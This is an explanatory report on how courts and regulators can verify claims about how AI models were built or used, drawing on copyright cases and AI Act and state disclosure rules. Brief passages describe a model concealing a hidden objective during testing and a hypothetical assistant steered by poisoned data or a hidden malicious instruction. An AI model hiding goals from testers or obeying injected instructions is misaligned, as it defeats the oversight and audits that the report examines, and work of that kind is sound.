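# Verifying claims about how an AI system works or was used, when a legal ruling depends on them

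## When a ruling depends on how an AI system works

Some legal decisions depend on facts about an artificial intelligence (AI) system that are not visible in its output. A copyright office may need to know whether a person or a program chose the details of a picture. A court may need to know which books a company used to build a chatbot, or whether the chatbot still contains copies of them. A process claim is a statement about how a model works, how someone made it or how someone used it, rather than about its output. The examiner (the agency official, court or appointed expert who must decide whether the claim is true) usually cannot observe these facts and depends on what developers and users say about them.

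In September 2022 the artist Jason Allen applied to register a picture with the U.S. Copyright Office. He had generated it with Midjourney, which turns written descriptions into images, and then retouched it. Allen told the Office that he had entered descriptions "at least 624 times", which in his view made him the author, but he would not disclose their wording. The Office therefore could not compare his requests with the resulting images, according to its brief in the lawsuit that followed, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It also could not see what Midjourney's model had done with any of the requests. It relied on Allen's summary and Midjourney's public user guide, and it refused the registration because he would not exclude the machine-made part. The court had still not ruled when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026)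 described the case in July 2026.

Allen's count of his prompts is self-attestation, a process claim backed only by the word of the person who benefits from it. Verifiable evidence, by contrast, is evidence that someone else can check without trusting the claimant. The clearest examples are in mathematics. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that a computer can check. Taylor (2026) pointed out in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that anyone can download those proofs and verify them in minutes. But this checks only the output, so it would not show a court whether a mathematician had supplied the decisive idea.

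### Three kinds of process claim

Some process claims concern how the model works. For instance, music publishers allege that Anthropic's chatbot Claude gives out their song lyrics when a user prompts it, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case note *Concord Music Group Inc v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

Others concern how the model was made. A judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that the company would have to face trial for downloading millions of them from pirate sites, the legal news service Law360 reported.

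The remaining kind concerns how much a person controlled the system, and Allen's application is the example.

The sorting is useful because each kind of question depends on evidence from a different place. Download records and staff testimony may be enough to show where a developer obtained a book, even if nobody understands the model's internal workings. Whether the model can recite the book is a question about the model itself. Evidence of control is often split between a user who knows what he typed and a company that knows what its software did next.

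A legal finding about control can also depend on a technical finding about how models work. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that prompts alone do not give a person sufficient control, and it tied that conclusion to "current generally available technology". The conclusion may therefore need revisiting when the models change. In its brief against Allen, the Office expressly leaves aside newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in plain English.

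### The technical terms

An AI model consists of computer code and a very large set of numbers, called weights. To set the weights, training software gives the model one example after another, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights determine what the model does with any new input. Developers guard, copy and update these numbers, and when lawyers argue over whether "the model" contains a work, they are mostly arguing about the weights.

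A prompt is the input, often text, in which a user describes the output they want. The model may receive a different prompt from the one the user typed. For example, the technical background in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* describes how ChatGPT automatically wrote longer, more detailed prompts for OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3. A user's own notes would not include the rewritten prompts.

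The same prompt can also give different results each time, because the software deliberately introduces randomness. Midjourney starts each picture from a field of visual noise, like television static, and the model refines it in stages towards an image that suits the prompt. A number called the random seed determines the starting noise, and the software picks a new seed for each image unless the user sets one. Text models commonly use randomness too. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. With only two plausible words at each of twenty steps, one prompt could lead to more than a million (2²⁰) different texts.

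The record in Allen's case contains twelve images that Midjourney made from one prompt, "celadon owl pitcher". All show a green ceramic owl, but the shape, the shade of green and the colour of the eyes vary. If the user had fixed the seed, repeating the prompt would have given nearly identical pictures, although some systems cannot guarantee perfect consistency even then. Being able to repeat a result does not mean the user controls it, because someone who sets the seed to 123 still does not know beforehand what picture it will give.

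A model can produce somebody else's text through memorisation or retrieval. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce part of its training data closely enough that people can recognise it. Retrieval means fetching documents from the web or a database at the moment of the query, so that the model can draw on them in its answer. A song lyric looks the same on the screen either way, but if the system has just fetched it from a website, its appearance is not evidence that the weights hold a copy. An examiner who has to rule on copies inside the model must therefore first find out whether retrieval was switched on.

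Software can also keep a log, a time-ordered record of its own operations. An interaction log records what a user entered, what the system returned and what happened next. It can settle many questions if someone kept it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that some of the most informative traces exist only briefly and that operators rarely save them. These include the model's intermediate calculations and the full text the system assembled for the model, which may contain retrieved documents and hidden instructions as well as the user's prompt.

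Logs, datasets and weights are files, which are easy to alter. The standard protection is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and designers of hash functions aim to make it impractical to create two files with the same fingerprint.

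A digital signature links a file's fingerprint, or hash, to its signer. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with the hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

If a developer hashes its model's weights on the day it is sued, signs the hash and lodges it with the court, the court's expert can later hash the file they receive and check whether it is the one the developer recorded. A match does not show that customers were using this version on the day of the alleged copying, since providers do update models without announcing it. A signed log can also contain false entries. Hashes and signatures protect a record from later tampering, but showing that the record was accurate when it was made requires other evidence.

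### Why the examiner cannot simply look

The weights are billions of numbers, and what the model has learned is spread across them. No line in the file states that the model has memorised a certain novel, or that it gives more attention to the word "owl" than to "celadon". As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, developers specify how models learn but not what they learn.

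The examiner also does not have the model's weights, because developers of commercial models normally keep them on their own machines and sell access to the outputs. Midjourney was not a party to Allen's dispute, and neither Allen nor the Office could inspect the model. Allen was therefore making a claim about his own control without having all the facts.

Developers have reasons for withholding information about their systems, and some of them are good. Weights and training methods are valuable trade secrets, and a leak of security details could help people who want to steal or misuse a model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for much deeper outside scrutiny of AI companies, but they accept that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. They add that interpreting such details takes expert judgement, so publishing them would not by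 itself enable an ordinary examiner to rule. They propose controlled access, for instance letting part of an audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

That answer requires experts, and public bodies have few. Jake Taylor helped to set up the US government's AI safety effort at its standards institute in 2023. By his account, the "small, excellent team" there lacked the funding and access to work alongside the leading developers, and the gap has not closed since. Taylor now runs an AI company that works on verifiable outputs, so he has an interest in the subject, but he is also criticizing a project he helped to set up. An ordinary registration office is even further from having such a team. The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year, or roughly two thousand per working day, and relies on the application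 and its correspondence with the applicant. It could not run a technical investigation into each picture even if every developer cooperated.

These obstacles produce two situations that look alike to an examiner. In one, nobody yet knows the answer. If a court asks why a model chose one phrase over another, or whether it has a tendency that has never shown in its behaviour, even the developer's own engineers may have no reliable answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which had guidance from over 100 independent experts, similarly describes how models acquire capabilities and behave as "often difficult to predict, even for developers", in a passage that Computer Weekly quoted.

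In the other situation the developer can tell but the examiner cannot. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented incident. A financial firm uses an AI assistant bought from a model provider, and the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be tampered training data, a corrupted document in the retrieval database, a malicious instruction hidden in a prompt, a model update or a weak check on transactions. The firm can search its logs and database, but it cannot examine the model. The provider can test whether the behaviour comes from the training data. An outside regulator sees the harmful outputs and, unless the firm and the provider cooperate, has to infer the rest with much lower confidence.

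An examiner should find out early which of these situations applies, because the remedies differ. A disclosure order can fix the regulator's problem, but it doesn't help when the knowledge does not exist, and the examiner may spend months obtaining model weights that no expert can interpret on the point in dispute. The examiner also shouldn't accept "AI is a black box" as an answer to every question, because a developer that cannot explain why its model wrote a sentence can still know which datasets it bought, which version was running on a given day and whether retrieval was on.

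### The order of steps

An examiner can work through the possible evidence in a rough order, beginning with what costs least and disturbs the parties least:

1. State the fact that someone has to prove, precisely enough that evidence could count against it.
2. Take the party's own statement.
3. Examine existing records. These include interaction logs and provenance records, which document where content, a dataset or a model came from and what people did to it.
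4. Run a black-box test, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs.
5. Carry out a white-box inspection, with access to the weights and the model's internal computations, and look at the company's internal documents where the claim calls for it.
6. Ask for cryptographic proof that the claim holds, where the developer can supply it without handing over the model.
7. Rule on whatever remains uncertain.

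Cryptographic proof reveals less than an inspection does, but it comes late in the order because someone has to build the means of producing it, often before the dispute begins. Logs expire and databases change, so the examiner should ask the parties at the very start to preserve and hash them, even if nobody ends up reading them.

Few cases need every step. The examiner can stop when the evidence fits the claim and the stakes.

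*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specified claim. The same test can therefore be enough for one claim and nearly worthless for another, partly because of the claims' logical form. Suppose a publisher says that a model can reproduce a certain lyric from its weights. A single black-box test that produces the lyric, with retrieval switched off and the lyric absent from the prompt, nearly settles the matter without any need to inspect the model's internals. If the developer says that the model can't reproduce any lyric, even ten thousand failed attempts don't prove it, because the next prompt might succeed. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the same distinction for safety claims in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability,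 but they can't rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model that has none. Some laws nevertheless assume that independent checkers have more access than they do, a difference known as the audit gap.

How much remaining doubt is tolerable depends on the stakes. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's access should be proportional to the scope of the audit and the assurance it has to provide, and the same reasoning suits an examiner. The Office says Allen could probably have registered his own contributions by adding a brief disclaimer of the machine-made material. A forensic study of Midjourney's weights would have been disproportionate. Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that the dispute over Anthropic's pirated books ended in a $1.5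 billion settlement, about $3,100 per title. With that much money at issue, months of expert work on a company's download records would be a small expense.

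## Stating the fact that has to be proved

Between November 2025 and November 2026, two courts and an adviser to a third considered whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The High Court in London held that the weights of an image model stored no copies of the claimant's photographs. One week later, a court in Munich held that models behind ChatGPT contained song lyrics. In the third case, the adviser to the EU's highest court found no evidence that Google had trained its models on the claimant's news articles.

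The legal tests in these cases made different facts decisive, and the parties brought different evidence, so the outcomes need not reflect a disagreement about how models work. For example, in London there was evidence that the developer trained its model on the claimant's works, but it did not help the claimant. In Munich the court did not need to know what was in the training data. In the EU case, such evidence would have been irrelevant on the adviser's reading of the law. An examiner who gathers evidence before writing down the fact in dispute can easily gather the wrong kind.

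### London: what counts as an infringing copy

Getty Images, which owns a large archive of photographs and film, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its pictures to train the model, but it abandoned the claim that Stability had copied them during training. According to *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. The judge did see evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's works, probably in the United States, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss. That evidence could not support the claim because UK copyright covers only acts in the UK.

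The remaining claim was about imports. UK law forbids a company to import or deal in an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Under the statutory definition given in Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge accepted that software can be an article. But according to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, she held that a model is an infringing copy only if it has at some point contained a copy of the work, even a temporary one.

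Getty had argued for a looser reading, under which it was enough that Stability copied the photographs while making the model. Training records could then have decided the case, without anyone examining what was in the weights. The judge called Getty's submission "entirely misconceived", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025).

That left Getty with little to argue, because both sides agreed that the weights do not store visual information from the training images. Getty could not assert as a fact that the weights included a copy, and there was no evidence of memorisation, as the legal commentator Farmaki points out. The judge concluded that the weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". That conclusion rests on a point the parties did not contest, although people now cite it as a ruling on how AI models work.

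Some of Stable Diffusion's pictures carried Getty's watermarks, and the judge found trade mark infringement for a limited number of them. This doesn't contradict her finding on copyright, because the same watermark appears on many photographs, and a model can learn to draw it without storing any one of them.

Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to find Stability liable after all, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

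### Munich: lyrics from a simple prompt

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The German rule on reproduction implements an EU directive that covers copying "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court applied this to a model in two steps. The lyrics had to be physically fixed in the model, and people had to be able to perceive them, if only indirectly through an interface such as a chat window.

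GEMA's evidence came from its own tests of ChatGPT, using GPT-4 and custom assistants built on GPT-4o. It entered simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of the pop song "Atemlos", and ChatGPT returned the lyrics, either exactly or with slight changes. The court compared the output with the original lyrics and concluded that the model had memorised them.

The court was right not to accept OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words, so its answers vary. If a prompt gives only a song's title, and the most likely next word is repeatedly the next word of the song, the information must be in the weights unless the system fetched the text from elsewhere. OpenAI's account describes how the software gets the lyric out, which is compatible with the lyric being in the weights.

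Meese reports that the lyrics were not freely available online, or at least not with the rightsholders' consent. That doesn't quite rule out retrieval, because a system can fetch lyrics that somebody posted without permission.

The simplicity of the prompts also mattered for liability. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because it controlled the process, but said control could pass to a user who "provoked" an output. How much effort it takes to extract a text is therefore legally relevant in Germany, and a claimant should document it.

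In July 2026 the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an American music generator. The evidence was stronger here because Suno did not dispute training its v3.5 and v4 models on the six songs at issue, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* reports that the court found the similarities between the songs and the outputs too extensive and specific to be a coincidence.

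The court also compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). A JPEG stores numbers from which software rebuilds an approximate picture, rather than a grid of pixels, but people still regard it as a copy. The comparison is a good answer to the argument that weights are "only statistics". It helps less in deciding which works a model holds, because a model may retain only a few of the works it was trained on, while a JPEG always holds its picture.

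The judgment against OpenAI is not final either. An appeal was pending when the law firm Bristows described the Suno ruling in *GEMA v Suno*.

### Luxembourg: training or retrieval

The Hungarian news portal operator Like Company sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard. A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret EU law. Before the judges decide such a case, an Advocate General may give an independent opinion, which does not bind them. Advocate General Szpunar gave his on 3 November (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

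The right in question is separate from copyright and lets press publishers control the "online use" of their publications by internet services. Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it claimed no copyright in the articles, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

The company's example was a single exchange. In July 2023 one of its sites reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. At some later date, an unknown user asked Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water. None of this was in the article, and the figures are inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

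According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*, Like Company argued that training Gemini had involved systematically copying its content. Szpunar found that "nothing supports the assumption" that Google had used the articles in training. He also concluded that training is not an online use of a press publication, so the publishers' right would not cover it in any case. He advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because they were hypothetical.

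He did presume that Gemini had retrieved the articles to answer users' queries, and he regards retrieval as an online use. The dolphin exchange only weakly supports this. The user's question already mentioned the singer, the dolphins, the lake and the name of the site, so a chatbot without access to the article could have invented the rest. But the presumption only makes the legal questions relevant, and the Budapest court must still decide the dispute. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had already called the case "factually murky". Google's log of the request, if one survives, would show whether Gemini fetched the page.

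*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, sets out two factors for deciding whether the chatbot infringed the publisher's reproduction right: whether it got round a paywall or another technical barrier to reach the article, and whether its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Access records are evidence on the first factor, and a side-by-side comparison of article and answer is evidence on the second. On this view, the facts that matter have little to do with the weights. Rijo reports that Szpunar thought the dolphin summary did not appear to meet the test.

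The opinion does discuss "the trained model in itself", under a heading which states that using protected works for training "involves acts of reproduction". But this discussion is in the part on hypothetical questions, where Szpunar warns that some of his views are provisional. It doesn't show that Gemini's weights contain Like Company's articles, since nothing in the case shows that Google trained on them. The judges began deliberating after the opinion and will rule later.

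### Did the tribunals disagree?

The two courts hardly disagreed on the facts, because a text model can hold a famous chorus while an image model holds no recognisable copy of a particular photograph. Farmaki notes that some models memorise works and others don't, and she expects the London ruling to apply to diffusion models, which refine noise into a picture, and to models that behave like Stable Diffusion. Even that may be too broad, because memorisation depends on the particular model and work as well as on the type of model.

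Imagining each court with the other's evidence helps separate fact from law. Getty would probably have lost in Munich too if it had no reproduced photograph and had agreed that the weights stored none. It is harder to predict whether GEMA would have won in London with its lyrics. Under the English test, a model that does contain a work could be an infringing copy. OpenAI could have relied on the English judge's description of weights as learned patterns, but that description came from a case with no evidence of memorisation.

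So the courts do disagree about the law, but more narrowly than the results suggest. They differ on whether information spread across the weights can count as a stored copy when a user can get the work back out. The Freelance writes that the Suno ruling directly contradicts the one in Getty's case. That is fair on this point of law, but the Munich court made no finding about Stable Diffusion.

The Munich court and Szpunar also disagree about whether the law permits the copying, which technical evidence could not settle. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The court applied the exception to compiling the training data but not to the training that follows. Szpunar's provisional view is that the exception generally covers training.

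American courts may reach a result close to the Munich court's. More than a hundred pending lawsuits in the United States and elsewhere allege that generative AI infringes copyright. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) find the US statute and case law largely unhelpful on whether a model's weights are a copy. They predict that courts applying current law will most likely find a copy of a work in a model only if it is "straightforward to extract" that work, though they consider this result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies, including Stability AI, in some of the cases discussed.) Under such a test, the parties would have to prove how hard the work is to extract.

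### Turning the legal test into a claim

Nobody can check the claim "ChatGPT contains our songs" as it stands. The examiner should rewrite it to name a model version, a date, a property and a threshold.

The version and date matter because a product name covers many models. Like Company's allegations run from June 2023 to May 2024. Google renamed its chatbot during that period, and Like Company's one example has no exact date, so an expert would not know which model to test. In the Suno dispute, an expert would know to test v3.5 and v4. In the London case the relevant period was longer, because a model that had held a copy at any time could be an infringing copy. The final weights alone would not settle that, so an expert would also want any versions the developer saved during training.

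The property to be proved should come from the legal test, even if something else is easier to measure. In the Munich case, the property was that the model could return the lyric to a user. For a press publisher, it may be that the system fetched a page from behind a paywall, which experiments on the weights will not help prove.

The threshold specifies how many words must match, how closely, in how many attempts, and with how much help from the prompt. The examiner should ask for a long match because short ones happen by chance. Suppose that someone who has never heard a song has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each next word. They would match three words in a row once in a thousand tries, but fifteen in a row only once in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). In real lyrics, some words are easier to guess than others, and a stock phrase proves little at any length.

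Legislators often leave the threshold out. Seth and Sankarapu point to the EU's AI Act, which requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. The Act does not define how accurate the interpretation must be or how anyone should verify it. In the trial of safety audits they propose, Seth and Sankarapu would accept only claims of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", where a checker can determine whether the model does X, using test cases the developer doesn't control. The checker or another independent body would set minimum thresholds before the evaluation began. This is a good rule for copyright cases too, because a party who has seen the results will be tempted to choose a threshold that suits them.

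The examiner should then note whether the claim is that something is present or absent, and write down what observation would refute it. The claims below are invented but based on the disputes above.

| What the party says | Rewritten claim | Type | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot contains our song." | On 3 March, with web search off, version 2 returns at least 30 consecutive words of the lyric in one or more of 100 runs of a prompt that gives only the title. | Presence | 100 runs without a match |
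| "Our model does not store lyrics." | No prompt that omits the lyric's own words makes version 2 return 30 consecutive words of any song in the claimant's catalogue. | Absence | One match |
| "The chatbot used our article." | On 3 March, the system fetched this page to answer this request. | Presence | A complete log of the request with no such fetch |
| "The model never held the photograph." | At no time during or after training did the weights of version 1 hold a recognisable copy of this picture. | Absence | Recovery of the picture from any saved version of the weights |

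If none of the hundred runs produces a match, the claim as written fails, but the lyric could still be in the weights, so the claimant may ask to try a better prompt. The examiner should decide at the start how many such attempts to allow, and should count the failed ones when judging how easy the text is to extract.

### Why one example can prove presence but not absence

Once the examiner has ruled out other sources for the text, one matching output proves that the text is present, but a claim that it is absent covers every prompt anyone could write, and nobody can try them all. Text models work with a vocabulary of word fragments, often tens of thousands of them. With 50,000 fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts twenty fragments long. A computer testing a million prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have tested fewer than 10²⁴. Most of the possible prompts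 are gibberish, but the examiner can't safely ignore them because odd prompts sometimes produce memorised text.

Randomness adds a second difficulty. The same prompt can fail to produce a match a thousand times and produce one on the next run, so failed runs can only show that the match rate is probably below some limit. If *p* is the chance of a match on each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 10,000 runs without a match, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that received a million such requests a day could still output the lyric up to about 300 times a day.

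Even this limit applies only to prompts chosen in the same way as those in the test. If the developer sampled ordinary customer requests, the result is weak evidence of what would happen when a user deliberately tries to extract a song.

A proof of presence is narrow too, since it holds only for one work in one version of the model. The Munich order against OpenAI covers nine lyrics, and GEMA would need further evidence for a tenth. Proof that the model holds nine famous songs makes it more likely that it holds other famous ones, but it is much weaker evidence for an obscure album track that appeared rarely in the training data.

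A party can sometimes prove, without relying on outputs, that a work is absent from a model's weights. If a songwriter first wrote a lyric after the developer had fixed the weights, the weights cannot have memorised it. A reliable record of all the training data could also prove absence, if neither the work nor any copy of it appears there. The cheapest way is for the parties to agree on the point, as they did in London.

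If none of these is available, the examiner can ask the developer to make a narrower claim. "Our model cannot reproduce lyrics" might become "with our filter on, version 2 returned no 30-word match in 10,000 runs of these prompts". The developer can prove that, and the court can decide whether it is enough. If it isn't, the outcome may depend on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when a fact stays uncertain.

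### The audit gap

A court can narrow a claim to fit the case in front of it, but regulators have less room to do this because legislators have already written broad claims into the law, including claims that something is absent. In a May 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu argue that recent AI laws call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, or that its most dangerous capabilities stay within limits, while outside checkers mostly see only the model's outputs.

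They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. They call reliance on such claims "fragile assurance". Jason Allen's count of 624 prompts would be fragile for the first reason, because he withheld their wording and nobody could repeat the exercise. If a developer offered 10,000 clean tests as proof that the system can never output a lyric, that claim would be fragile for the second reason, even if anyone could rerun the tests. A fragile claim may still be true, and Allen may well have entered all 624 prompts.

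To estimate the audit gap, they placed the access that a law's accepted evidence presumes and the access that checkers can get on the same five-level scale. From lowest to highest, the levels are black-box testing, access to documents, partial access to the model's internals, full white-box access and what they call "state-embedded" access. They coded an instrument green if checkers already have the necessary access, amber if a controlled-access arrangement could close the gap, and red if the necessary access is not in use anywhere.

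They applied this to 21 instruments. Seventeen are laws and guidelines that thirteen jurisdictions adopted or strengthened after 2019. The other four, which include a vetoed Californian bill and AI companies' voluntary frameworks, are there for comparison. They discuss seven of the 21 in detail. They rated Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, partly green because many of the properties it covers can be tested from outside. They rated California's law on frontier AI, SB-53, red. The vetoed bill would have required third-party safety determinations, which SB-53 replaced with disclosure while keeping the claims about catastrophic risk. They rated the other five, including the EU's AI Act, amber.

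The colours depend on several judgements. The authors defined checkers' access as the highest level that four evaluation organisations routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. They acknowledge that this is partly a view of what access checkers ought to be able to get. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

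The published codes are also hard to reconcile with the stated rule. The relevant article of the EU's AI Act and SB-53 have the same access code, black-box tests plus documents, but one is amber and the other red. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a code for black-box access only, which checkers already have, so the rule should make it green, but it is amber. The researchers probably also weighed each instrument's wording on hidden properties, which is open to interpretation. They report that their overall result holds under plausible changes to the disputed codes, but the exercise is still better read as organised expert opinion than as a measurement.

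Seth and Sankarapu discuss a serious objection to the whole argument. Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices without proof that they can never fail. They accept probabilities of failure, which good behavioural tests could also supply for AI. Seth and Sankarapu agree where the property is narrow and testable. Otherwise, they reply that aircraft fail in better-understood ways and that physics limits the conditions they meet, whereas a general-purpose AI model has no comparable limits. The 3-in-10,000 figure for lyrics has the same weakness, because it stops being reliable once users behave differently from the testers.

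One proposed remedy is to write into law what each type of evidence can establish, and to add evidence from inside the model, such as results from probes that read its internal state. If that evidence cannot be reproduced reliably, regulators would instead narrow the claims that developers must substantiate.

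## Taking the party's own statement

Once the claim is written down, the examiner can ask the party whether it is true. Nearly every legal regime for AI starts this way, because asking takes little time or money and the party often knows things that nobody else does. A company can look up in an afternoon which model version it was running in March, while an outside expert might need months to work it out. The US Copyright Office is so busy that it could not function without relying on what applicants disclose.

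The party also has the most to gain from a particular answer. *Don't Trust the Process* (2026) suggests that competition may tempt AI developers to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier.

But some answers don't serve the party's interests. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on GEMA's songs, so the Munich court did not have to hear arguments about the training data. An admission like that is much stronger evidence than self-attestation. A denial is also useful because it commits the party to an account that later evidence can contradict.

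### What a useful statement contains

"We respect copyright and our model does not store lyrics" is nearly useless as evidence, because it names no model, no date and no person. Compare this invented statement from a developer accused of reproducing a song:

> I am head of deployment. From 1 February to 30 April, the chatbot ran version 2 of our model. I have attached the hash of its weights. Web search was off unless the user switched it on. I know this from the deployment logs, which we will keep until the case ends. I have not examined the training data. If I learn that any of this is wrong or incomplete, I will correct it within ten days.

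An expert who reads the party's statement knows which model to test and which logs to ask for. The court knows whom to question, which gives the signatory a reason to be careful. The signatory should know the facts and separate what she has seen from what colleagues told her. If she admits that she has not examined the training data, the examiner knows to find someone who has.

The duty to correct matters more for AI than for most products because developers change their models so often that a statement accurate in February can be false by April. The duty to keep records matters because without them a statement becomes harder to check over time.

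Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) recommends checking a performance claim by asking what exactly the developer is claiming, what it tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. If a developer says its filter blocks copyrighted lyrics but tested it only on English pop songs, the test provides little evidence about how the filter handles German lyrics.

The examiner should also ask an open question, such as "What else do you know that might change our view?" A party can answer a list of narrow questions truthfully and still leave out the most important fact.

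### A provider's finding that its system is not high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system normally counts as high-risk if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. But under Article 6(3) the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, may conclude that its own system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from those duties.

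*Article 6* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows this if the system is intended to do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their performance at work, is always high-risk.

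All four conditions depend on what the provider intends, so the provider is well placed to describe its system in a way that meets them. Software that puts job applicants' CVs into a standard layout plausibly performs a narrow procedural task. If it also ranks the applicants, it is probably profiling them, which would make the exemption unavailable. The provider's advertisements are useful evidence because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional material. A company that tells the regulator "we reformat CVs" but tells customers "we find your best candidates" needs to explain the inconsistency.

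The provider must document its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but Parliament and the member states refused, according to the law firm Cooley. They agreed instead to simplify it. The original list of required information, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, included "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption and the countries where the system was on sale. The current list, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, omits both. Providers now enter the system's purpose and the condition they rely on for the exemption, and must keep the entry up to date.

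The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that made these changes, describes them as cutting costs without weakening protection, since authorities can still request the full assessment. The saving looks small, because the provider must still write down its reasons. It is outweighed by the loss of information, since outsiders can no longer read those reasons and officials searching the database have less information for choosing which assessments to request.

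Nobody has to approve the provider's finding. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, a national market surveillance authority evaluates the system only if it has "sufficient reason" to think the finding is wrong. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply in time, or one that misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it does not face a fine under this article, so the authority may have to prove the provider's intent.

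The criteria are also unsettled. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

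There is time to settle them, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules now start on 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices, where Article 6(3) does not apply. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

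### Safety disclosures in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

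The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. An investigator who becomes suspicious within that time can still compare the public and private versions.

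New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, and it too relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

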